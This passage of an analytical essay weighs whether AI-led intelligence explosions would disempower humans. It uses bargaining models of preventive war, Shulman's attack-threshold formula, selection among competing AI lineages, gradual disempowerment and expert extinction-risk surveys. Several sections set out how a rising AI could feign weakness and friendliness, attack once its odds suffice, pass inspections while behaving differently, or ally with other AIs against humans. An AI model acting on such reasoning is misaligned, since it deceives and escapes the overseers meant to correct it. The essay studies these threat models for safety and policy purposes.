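which simplifies to p₂ − 2p₁ > 2c. With the numbers above, that is 0.35 > 0.2. If the AI's later chance of winning were 0.7 instead of 0.95, peace would be worth between 1.2 and 1.4 to humans, depending on who set the terms. If the AI's chance were already above 0.375 now, fighting would be worth less to humans than the 1.15 they might get from peace. So preventive war tempts humans most while the AI is still weak but they expect it to become strong.

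More periods make the problem worse. Fearon's own model has infinitely many, with each period's prize worth a fraction δ of the one before. The declining side attacks if

$$\delta p_2-p_1>c\,(1-\delta)^2.$$

With δ = 0.9 and the same c and p₁, humans should attack if they expect the AI's chance of winning to rise from 30% to just 34%, because the losses from a single fight are small compared with an endless series of prizes.

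Humans in this model attack because they fear the peace they would have to accept, not because they expect the AI to attack later. Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders took large risks partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. He doesn't think this fear caused the First World War by itself.

Humans might be able to "fight" a weak AI just by switching it off, which would be no disaster for them, but it would be bad for them to miss the chance. They might miss it for the reason Fearon gives in his other explanation for war, which is that each side has private information and reasons to mislead. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan couldn't correct them by explaining how good its army was, because Russia had no reason to believe it and revealing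 the details would have made Japan's plan of attack less likely to work. A rising AI has a simpler motive to hide its strength. It gets 0.5 if humans fight now and at least 0.85 if they wait, so it does best to look weak and friendly. Humans could therefore infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do once it was stronger.

Trade could also lead humans to wait too long. Suppose the AI's work in the first period is worth an extra 0.2 to humans, as long as they don't attack. Peace is now worth up to 1.35 to them, more than the 1.3 from attacking, so they don't attack. That may be the right choice, but they still enter the second period with almost no power and a claim to at most 0.15 of the prize. In this case, trade of the kind in Salib and Goldstein's game prevents the war but doesn't stop humans from losing control.

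### What could make a promise credible?

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AI systems that might defeat humanity but can't be sure of it. He argues that such a system would compare what it expects from cooperating with what it would get from a successful attack and from a failed one. Call these values C, S and F. It attacks if its chance of success, p, satisfies

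$$p>\frac{C-F}{S-F}.$$

If an AI expects its owners to delete it however well it behaves, cooperating is worth no more to it than a failed attack (C = F), so it will attack if it has any chance of winning. This is Salib and Goldstein's complaint about present law. Humans can raise the odds the AI would need before attacking by giving a cooperative AI something it values and making sure it would lose this if it attacked.

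If reliably safe systems prove impossible to build, Shulman suggests building ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy. The agent described earlier, for example, has a goal that is half satisfied by 0.1% of all resources. If humans offer it that much, it attacks when its chance of success is above about 50%. If they offer 1%, the threshold rises to 91%. For an agent that values resources in proportion, the same increase raises the threshold only from 0.1% to 1%. How much a larger offer helps therefore depends heavily on the system's goal, which humans may not know.

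He also suggests that humans credibly commit to narrowing the gap between C and S. This is hard because the AI has to believe that its owners and future governments won't take back what they gave it once they feel safe. Contracts that courts regularly enforce would give it some evidence of this, but a promise that a company could cancel by changing its policy would give it very little.

No offer is likely to restrain an AI that is almost certain to win. If its chance of winning is 99.9%, and failure is worth nothing to it, it will cooperate only if cooperation is worth at least 99.9% as much to it as victory. Humans would have to get a binding promise from it earlier, while it still had a serious chance of losing.

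The rising side could limit its own future strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the motive for preventive war. If the AI accepted limits that kept its later chance of winning at 0.5, peace would be worth at least 1.4 to humans, so they wouldn't attack. The AI could still end up with 0.6, more than the 0.5 it would expect from a fight now. This might mean leaving power stations, chip factories and weapons under human control. But the limits would have to keep working as the AI got better at getting round them, and they would rule out offering it large amounts of computing power in return.

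An enforcer stronger than either side would also solve the problem. But the only enforcers strong enough to restrain a superintelligence might be other AI systems, which would have their own aims.

Unlike a state, an AI might be able to rewrite its own goals so that it would still want to keep the promise when it was strong. This could be one of the exceptions Häggström allows, in which changing a goal serves the old one better. An AI that cared only about its share of the prizes would do better to become one that reliably settles for 0.6 than to fight now for 0.5. Humans would have to be able to check that the change was real and that the AI hadn't kept a copy of itself with the old goals, which would require much better ways of reading a system's aims than talking to it.

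## What happens if many AI systems compete with one another?

In a multipolar outcome, where many AI systems of comparable strength compete, the systems might restrain one another better than humans could restrain any of them. This restraint would be missing under a singleton, a single decision-maker that dominates the world. But competition could also push humans aside, even if no AI system had the goal of taking over.

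### Selection without intent

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection, which doesn't depend on DNA. It needs only three conditions, set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- **Variation.** Armies, companies and individuals will want different AI systems for different jobs.
- **Retention.** New systems resemble earlier ones. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments.
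- **Differing fitness.** People and AI systems copy or imitate some designs more than others.

Web browsers meet all three conditions. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft's replacement for it runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

Hendrycks expects the AI systems that spread most to be "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that spread them at the expense of others. A system that takes over a job and leaves a person unemployed can be selfish in this sense without wishing to harm anyone. If a company uses two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other built into its daily work, managers will probably keep the second for longer. Similarly, a system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told not to break it, so it will tend to earn more. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives another example,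 an AI system that helps people develop smarter successors whose workings are harder for humans to understand. An AI-led explosion would offer many chances to do that.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticises Hendrycks for relying on verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. That's a fair complaint, but simple arithmetic can fill part of the gap. Call a family of AI systems, each copied or developed from an earlier one, a lineage. If a lineage starts with a share s₀ of all resources and grows at a rate g while its rivals grow at a rate h, its share after t years is

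$$s_t=\frac{s_0(1+g)^t}{s_0(1+g)^t+(1-s_0)(1+h)^t}.$$

Suppose the lineage starts with 1% and grows 20% a year because it reinvests more, while everyone else grows 10% a year.

| Years | Lineage's share of resources | Rivals' resources, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4% | 2.6 times |
| 25 | 8% | 11 times |
| 50 | 44% | 117 times |
| 75 | 87% | 1,270 times |
| 100 | 98% | 13,800 times |

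The lineage holds more than half after about 53 years without attacking anyone, and its rivals get richer the whole time. This could happen much sooner in an industrial explosion. If the lineage doubled every year and its rivals doubled every two years, it would hold half after about 13 years.

The arithmetic makes it harder to rely on AI systems having satiable goals. A system that soon has enough may be safe to live with, but it also has little reason to grow. If such systems held 99% of all resources and stopped growing, while the other 1% kept growing 20% a year, the growing systems would hold half after about 25 years. So systems with large appetites could come to control most resources even if they were rare at first. (Hendrycks doesn't expect a paperclip maximiser to do well, because its rivals wouldn't waste effort on paperclips.)

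The example assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts for decades. If the rivals copied the lineage's methods after ten years, its share would stop rising at 2.4%. That would do little to help humans, because every AI system would then be growing 20% a year.

### How kindness fares

Hendrycks suggests that competition could gradually eliminate every value except fitness, by which he means success at spreading. AI systems that can edit their own goals might come to value fitness directly, and those that cared about anything else would fall behind.

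How quickly they would fall behind depends on how much the other value slows their growth. Suppose most AI systems grow 20% a year, and one uses enough resources to help humans that it grows only 19%. Its size relative to its rivals halves in about 83 years. If helping humans slows its growth only to 19.98%, halving takes more than 4,000 years. So competition removes kindness fairly quickly when it slows growth substantially, but barely affects it when the slowdown is tiny.

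The early years, while industry is still growing on Earth, are the most dangerous because AI systems would then have the most to lose by falling behind. Even a short pause to protect people could leave a system behind its rivals. Once a system had spread into space, it would give up little by sparing humans.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose control because the institutions that serve them no longer need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen through a series of small improvements in AI, with no sudden jump in ability. Their argument has six steps:

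1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these institutions useful to them partly by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI systems replace that work and thought, people have less influence of both kinds.
4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
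5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others, since wealth can buy political power and political power can protect wealth.
6. People end up permanently unable to command resources or influence what happens.

In the economy, a company that keeps paying people while its competitors use cheaper AI will lose business. As people earn less, their spending has less effect on what companies produce. In culture, AI systems make more of what people read and watch, and may exploit human weaknesses to hold people's attention.

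The state is perhaps the most worrying case, because people might otherwise rely on it to fix the economy. Governments have always needed citizens as workers, soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If human labour accounts for 60% of what a country produces, a general strike threatens most of the economy, so the government has to negotiate. If labour accounts for only 1%, an economy growing 30% a year makes up the loss in two weeks. People could still vote, but if AI systems replaced officials, police and soldiers, election results would take effect only if those systems carried them out.

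A state that still answered to its citizens could tax AI companies and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution can be relied on to correct the others, because the companies could use their wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. A country that limited its use of AI would also be at a disadvantage against countries that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs. People who are only relatively disempowered may still be richer than they are now, like the slower-growing rivals in the table. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to absolute disempowerment, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive, and classes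 the risk as unintentional. Relative disempowerment can also become absolute if AI systems outbid people for things in fixed supply, such as farmland.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), thinks this story leaves out how people would react. He points out that all the feedback in the scenario makes matters worse and none of it slows the process down. In real societies, people notice what is happening to them, and some organise against it. He expects serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money.

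Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to lose power without resisting. But the strike example suggests that resistance works best while governments and companies still need human labour. People might change the outcome if they organised early, but they would have much less to bargain with once most of them had lost their jobs. How quickly AI takes over human work may therefore matter as much as whether people object.

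### Could rivals keep one another in check?

Hendrycks thinks that other AI systems may be the best defence against a selfish one. He proposes that humans help AI systems form an alliance, which he calls an AI "Leviathan", Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign power. He models it on an anthropological account in which members of early human groups banded together against anyone who tried to dominate them. Weapons helped because they let several weaker people defeat a strong one.

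An alliance like this works only if no single AI system is stronger than all the others combined. In the table, the others have about 53 years to act before the fast-growing lineage outgrows them all combined. If that lineage doubled every year and the others every two years, they would have 13 years. They would have good reason to act, since even an AI system with modest goals could lose everything to a dominant rival. But each would prefer to let the others do the fighting, and winning would become harder the longer they waited.

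Even if humans were weak, they might be useful allies to competing AI systems. Suppose two AI systems each have 45% of all power, humans have 10%, and any majority wins. Any two of the three can defeat the third, so humans are as valuable an ally as either AI system. But if one AI system has 51%, it can win alone and doesn't need the humans' 10%.

The two AI systems could also join forces against the humans. They would then have 10 points of power to divide, or 5 each. An AI system that allied with the humans against the other AI system would have 45 points to divide with them. Suppose it took 30 of these and left the humans 15. If c is the extra cost of fighting its rival rather than the humans, the alliance with humans pays when

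$$30-c>5,$$

or when c is below 25 points. Fighting an equal usually costs much more than fighting someone weak, so the AI systems might well prefer to divide what the humans have. Victory would be dangerous for the humans too. Before counting losses, their ally would have 75% of all power and would no longer need them. They are safest if neither AI system ever wins.

A balance between AI systems is therefore most likely to protect humans if humans control something that each side needs and can't easily seize, such as chip factories or power stations. It also helps if the AI systems don't trust one another. An AI system that broke its promises to humans might then look like a bad partner to the rest, which is how shared law could protect people.

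Hendrycks gives reasons to expect AI systems to cooperate more readily with one another than with humans. Returning favours makes sense only with partners who have something to offer, and humans would have less and less. AI systems would also resemble each other more than they resemble people. If millions of them were copies of a few models, they might behave like a few large parties, which would reach agreement more easily. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. The same ability could let AI systems commit to a deal that left humans out.

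Hendrycks accepts that an alliance of AI systems would be catastrophic if its members turned against humans. He suggests building AI systems that can't spread without human help, but admits that systems which escaped this restriction would have an advantage.

### Can humans control the competition?

For now, people decide which AI systems to copy. Farmers have bred animals to be useful and docile, and developers could do the same with AI. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to justify his three conditions, shows where their choices enter:

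$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

Here z is a trait, such as greed for resources, w is how much each system grows over a period, and a bar means an average. The covariance is positive if greedier systems grow faster. The last term covers changes to the systems themselves, so developers can cancel out selection by making each new version less greedy. In the lineage example, they would have to turn about one-twelfth of the fast-growing systems into ordinary ones every year.

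That looks manageable, as long as developers can identify the right systems. A single purge would help much less than steady correction. If inspectors removed nine-tenths of the lineage at the start and then stopped, the rest would still hold half of all resources after about 79 years, instead of 53. The survivors might also be the systems best at passing inspections. Hendrycks compares them to Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted more on the road.

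Hendrycks opposes giving AI systems rights for the next several decades because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems persist. This conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property so that they have a reason to keep the peace. Their proposal seems better suited to a few AI systems that might fight humans, while Hendrycks's position seems better suited to a large population in which the greediest systems would buy the most computing power.

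The objection that humans select the AI systems is a good one, because in late 2026 people at the laboratories still choose which models to train and release. But they choose under pressure from competitors, and they would have much less say if AI systems took over designing their own successors.

Rules could reduce that pressure. Hendrycks describes a war in which commanders see a 10% chance of losing control of their AI systems if they give them more autonomy, but expect certain defeat if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. Suppose two equal sides both go ahead and their risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses control is

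$$1-0.9^2=19\%.$$

If both refused, each would be just as likely to win the war but would avoid this risk. So both would benefit from a rule they could enforce, even if neither cared about the other.

Such rules have precedents. Hendrycks points to nuclear treaties and American aviation, where regulators approve new aircraft and deaths on commercial flights fell by 95% in 20 years. But aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, and he thinks AI rules have to come before the disasters.

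Political leaders in 2026 often talk as if a race can't be avoided. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for policies that speed up American innovation and slow down rivals. Rendall and colleagues also find that China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders may be helping to create the race they fear, and an agreement is still possible.

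Competition between laboratories is easier to see. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks shows that a company can slow down on its own, but few would want to do so for long when rivals are only a few months behind. The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose would remove most of the disadvantage of slowing down relative to other American companies, but it wouldn't by itself bind Chinese ones.

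Governments could also agree to cap growth. If nobody could grow faster than 10% a year, the lineage that started with 1% would stay at 1%. The cap wouldn't have to work perfectly, because a lineage that cheated and grew 12% a year would have only 2.4% after 50 years, which would leave plenty of time to catch it.

Checking compliance would be harder for software than for industry. Inspectors can count power stations and chip factories, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. A cap on hardware could slow an industrial explosion without slowing one driven by better software. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins.

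## How bad would the outcomes be, and would human-led routes do better?

If trade, law and rivalry all failed to protect people, AI systems would decide what happened to them. Extinction is the worst of several possible outcomes, which this table lists roughly from worst to best for humans.

| Outcome | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Something kills every human, or leaves so few that the survivors die out. |
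| Survival without power | AI systems take control but leave people alive, on terms the AI systems choose. |
| Comfortable dependence | AI systems provide well for people and keep doing so, though people can't make them. |
| Merger with machines | People can join their minds to machines and still be themselves afterwards. |
| A good future under human direction | AI systems do what people want, and no small group keeps that power for itself. |

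Extinction is harder to cause than a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an event could kill billions without causing extinction, and that whatever destroyed the world's institutions would need some further way to reach the survivors. A pandemic that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million alive. To kill the rest, AI systems would have to hunt them down or make Earth uninhabitable, as the waste heat from an industrial explosion might. But civilization wouldn't have to collapse first, since AI systems could keep it running until everyone was dead.

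People who survived on a small share of resources would not necessarily be poor. A billionth of the Sun's output, divided among eight billion people, is about 48 megawatts each, or some 20,000 times what the average person uses now. They would have to use it away from Earth, because the total is about twice the sunlight that reaches the planet. The same share could support people in great luxury, in a crowded shelter or in frozen storage. How they lived would depend less on the size of their share than on what the AI systems let them do with it.

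Comfortable dependence is close to the retirement Hanson hopes for, except that he expects law to protect the retirees. Without that protection, people could do nothing if the machines started providing less. People would lose little if they chose this life and could still change their minds, but if it were forced on them, they would lose control of their future, however well they lived.

### How likely do people think the worst outcomes are?

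The research group AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI venues how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

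In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024), 68.3% of researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

About a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers also depend a great deal on wording. Researchers put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date moved 56 years, to 2098. Given how much wording affects the answers, a few percentage points of extinction risk don't mean much.

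Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames the extinction question. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. That result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

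In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts about a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 under two scenarios. The median was 2% if progress is slow and AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI by then matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

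An MIT panel of 272 experts used a much lower bar. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel thought 18 of 24 kinds of risk were more than 10% likely to cause one by 2030.

Several well-known researchers gave personal estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google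 DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Geoffrey Hinton's figure is often stated too strongly. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports him saying there is a 10% chance. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives a fuller account of his BBC interview, in which he agreed that a 10% chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" and said that nobody knows how to estimate it. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article also changes Hubinger's timeframe to "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten.

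| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | None | 10% (median) |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow AI progress | 2% (median) |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 10% (median) |
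| MIT panel | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage | 2030 | No added safeguards | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Hinton | Extinction | Ten years | None | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | None | Above 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | None | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

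### Why the figures don't add up to one answer

Five rows of the table list 10%, for events ranging from the death of everyone to $100 billion in losses. Averaging them would not give the probability of any one of these events. Even within the AI Impacts survey, two people could both answer 10% when one gives extinction 2% and permanent disempowerment 8%, and the other gives extinction the full 10%.

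The deadlines and conditions attached to estimates change the numbers just as much. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade until 2100, the total would be about 54%, but someone who expects the danger to pass once people learn to control AI would give a much lower total. If Williams thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and put the risk at 10% in that case, his overall estimate would be 40% rather than 70%.

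The choice of average matters too. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%. The 2023 survey roughly fits this pattern, with a minority of very high estimates pulling the mean to three times the median.

The estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question as AI Impacts to the audience of an event at Harvard, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who go to an evening event about AI risk are not a random sample, and the question also included an added remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded". Irving's estimate comes from interviews by Palisade Research, which approached people through its own contacts. Palisade admits the sample isn't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.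 Surveys of AI researchers may be biased the other way, because people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to work in it, a problem that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises.

The estimates are also not independent. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was also 10%, and 90% of their answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. People also read one another's estimates. Hinton endorsed the same figure and deadline that Hubinger gave that week.

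The largest gap is that hardly anyone asks how likely a bad outcome would be if AI systems led an intelligence explosion. Estimates of overall risk don't answer this, because they also depend on how likely the explosion is. Suppose two people both put the overall risk at 10% and think all of it comes from such an explosion. If one of them gives the explosion a 20% chance of happening, she must think it would have a 50% chance of ending badly. If the other considers it certain, she must think that chance is only 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario comes closest to the right question, and experts gave five times the risk under it that they gave under slow progress. But it describes how capable AI becomes by 2030, not who leads the research, and it leaves out disempowerment without mass death.

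That omission matters because some researchers worry more about humans losing control of AI than about AI killing people. Christiano thinks AI systems might well spare people. But in September he said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He would count as worried in the AI Impacts survey, but possibly not in a survey about deaths.

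### Enhancement, fusion or replacement

People who want humans to lead the explosion hope that minds with human origins would keep human values. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, contrasts three futures. In the one he associates with Good and Yudkowsky, software improves itself and leaves biological humans behind. In Kurzweil's, humans fuse with machines and eventually upload themselves. Pearce prefers a third, in which humans rewrite their genes and remain biological at the core, with AI as a tool.

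The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that tiny devices in the brain would link it to computers, and that by 2045 the machine part of human intelligence would vastly exceed the biological part. Merging is attractive because there would be no separate machine species to fight. But suppose a merged mind starts as half brain and half machine, and the machine half doubles in power every year. After ten years, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total. It might still set the goals, as a small part of a human brain sets off hunger. It might also have no real influence, in which case merging would amount to replacing humans with machines.

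An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes a less equal arrangement, in which people use technology to enhance their brains, then let digital intelligence manage the enhancement. They would become superhuman by present standards but remain inferior to the machines. By the definition used here, that wouldn't be a human-led explosion.

*The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes an intelligence explosion driven by biological humans. Each improvement in AI helps people model and edit their own genes, which makes them smarter and better able to use AI. Pearce expects "symbiosis" followed by metamorphosis, rather than the simple replacement of humans. He also thinks digital computers have no experience, so a future of pure software could contain a great deal of intelligence but no one able to enjoy it.

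Pearce's examples show how hard the biology is. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but became more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person with the same change might add another to dull the pain, but admits that the complications soon multiply. Trials in long-lived humans would take decades, and he doubts they could be well controlled because almost every person is genetically unique.

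### Machines may get there first

Pearce estimates that enhancement through successive generations of children would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. For example, if each generation were 10% more intelligent than its parents and had children at 25, a hundredfold rise in intelligence would take 49 generations, or more than 1,200 years. AI laboratories that waited 60 to 90 days between generations, as Amodei proposes, could produce 49 generations in 8 to 12 years, plus training time. Editing the genes of living adults would avoid the wait for children, but Pearce expects that to become powerful later this century, while the projections for automated AI research are for this decade.

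Whole brain emulation might be faster, because emulated people could run at the speed of computers and copy themselves. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots* that ten trillion calculations a second would match a human brain, based on the computing needed to do the work of a retina. Modern AI chips are far faster than that. Nobody has emulated a human brain on them, because researchers would also have to scan one in enough detail and understand what the details do. AI developers could use the same chips immediately. Work on emulation might also help them, since engineers can borrow some of a brain's methods long before they can copy a whole one.

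A human-led explosion probably requires people to hold AI back for decades. If they can do that, they have already solved much of the coordination problem that makes an AI-led explosion dangerous. They might then use the time to pursue human enhancement, but they would need some other way to get that time in the first place.

AI systems could also help people catch up. A rule might require each generation of AI to raise human intelligence before building the next. AI development would then move only as fast as human biology allowed, so a laboratory that ignored the rule would quickly pull ahead.

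### Smarter humans are still humans

Pearce thinks the biggest threat to the future of sentient life is human nature in its present form, and points out that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. He doesn't assume that enhanced people would be kind, so he wants people to change their motives as well as their intelligence, for example by making themselves more empathetic.

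But he also expects enthusiasts to edit their own genes much as programmers modify open-source software, and governments to struggle to stop them. That seems to undermine the plan, because people who can choose their own edits can raise their intelligence without raising their compassion, and those who most need compassion are probably the least likely to want it. A government could make the edits for compassion compulsory, but it would then need a great deal of power over its citizens' minds.

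Emulated humans raise an economic problem even if nobody treats them cruelly. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson concluded that competition would push their wages down to about the cost of running them. Suppose an emulated programmer earns $30 an hour and the hardware she runs on rents for $1. Each extra copy initially earns $29 an hour more than it costs, so people keep making copies. If pay halves whenever the number of workers quadruples, it reaches $1 when there are 900 times as many workers, which takes about ten doublings.

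Cheaper hardware wouldn't help the workers for long, because more copies would then be worth running and pay would fall again. It also wouldn't help if most emulated people refused to be copied, because the few who agreed would soon do most of the work, just as the fast-growing lineage came to hold most resources without attacking anyone.

Hanson thinks this would be less miserable than it sounds. Emulated people at subsistence wouldn't be hungry or ill, and he expects most of them to find their lives worth living. Biological humans would do well as long as their investments grew with the economy, but those with no savings and nobody to support them could starve. All the workers in this economy have human minds and values, so competition for resources can arise without alien aims. It requires only that minds are cheap to copy and that their owners profit from copying them. Human sympathy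 might make it easier to agree on a limit to copying, but, as with limits on AI, the difficulty would be getting it to bind everyone.

### Would a human dictator be better than an AI one?

People could stay in charge of AI and still lose their freedom to other people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. China and Russia already are. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will be too.

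In Forethought's research note, Tom Davidson tentatively leans towards the view that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by humans. He expects AI systems to be nicer than people on average, partly because evolution often rewarded cruelty and selfishness. But the groups to compare are the humans and the AI systems that would seize power, and each would probably be worse than the average of its kind.

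AI systems could have better values than humans on average, but those that seize power could still have worse values than humans who do. In an invented example, where higher scores mean better values, humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. If only those scoring below −1 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.2.

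Davidson thinks this overstates the danger from AI, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and other people's freedom than on their goals. If an AI took over, its developers would have failed to make it obedient, but they might still have given it fairly good goals. People who would seize the world are likely to be unusually self-obsessed, and humans can be vengeful or sadistic in ways he thinks AI systems probably won't be. He also expects a superintelligent ruler to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who took AI advice might avoid them too.

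He gives the best objection himself, which is that developers will increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks that reward getting things done, and less of the training will be about kindness. A system with those drives might use the future for something people would find almost worthless. A commenter on Forethought's note wrote that several people who had considered the question earlier concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

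The answer also depends on which outcomes you fear most. A human dictator would very likely keep other humans alive, if only for company or admiration, so extinction seems more likely under AI. But a human ruler seems more likely to torture people or take revenge. Davidson's comparison is mostly about how well the ruler would use the whole future, and people alive today might reasonably care more about being part of it. In practice the two dangers overlap, since anyone who wanted to seize the world would probably use AI systems to do it. An intelligence explosion in which AI systems do all the research and obey one person would be a disaster for nearly everyone else, even if the systems were fully aligned with that person.

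### Might replacement be acceptable?

Some people deny that the end of human leadership would be a loss. Moravec called intelligent robots humanity's "mind children" and thought people should be glad to see them go further than humans could. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than resist it. Edge's *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* calls it incredibly unlikely that *Homo sapiens* will still be the dominant intelligence on Earth in a thousand years, and asks whether anyone thoughtful wants humanity to be "evolution's final word".

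The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes the most careful case for replacing humanity with artificial beings. Shiller argues that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so without sacrificing much themselves. If people become able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, those beings could have better lives than human descendants would with the same resources. He concludes that people should then arrange for humanity to die out and leave the planet to the artificial beings.

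Shiller's argument doesn't cover a takeover. He assumes that people choose their successors' traits, whereas in the pessimistic argument nobody has managed to do that. He also assumes that present people would lose little, which might be true if they simply had fewer children but is plainly false if AI systems kill them.

Even a gentle replacement would be a loss for people alive now. Many of them want children and grandchildren, and care about languages, religions and places that the successors might not keep up. Shiller could reply that every generation loses some of this, and that Victorian parents would have disliked much about the present. That is true, but the Victorians' great-grandchildren shared most of their needs and pleasures, and the successors might not.

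The successors might also have no experiences. Pearce is sure that digital computers have none. He seems too certain, since there is no agreed test for consciousness, but even doubt weakens the case for replacing people with them. If the successors' lives would be five times as good as human ones, but there is a 10% chance that they have experiences at all, replacing people with them would halve the expected value of the future. Or they might have experiences but spend their lives on something pointless, such as counting sand.

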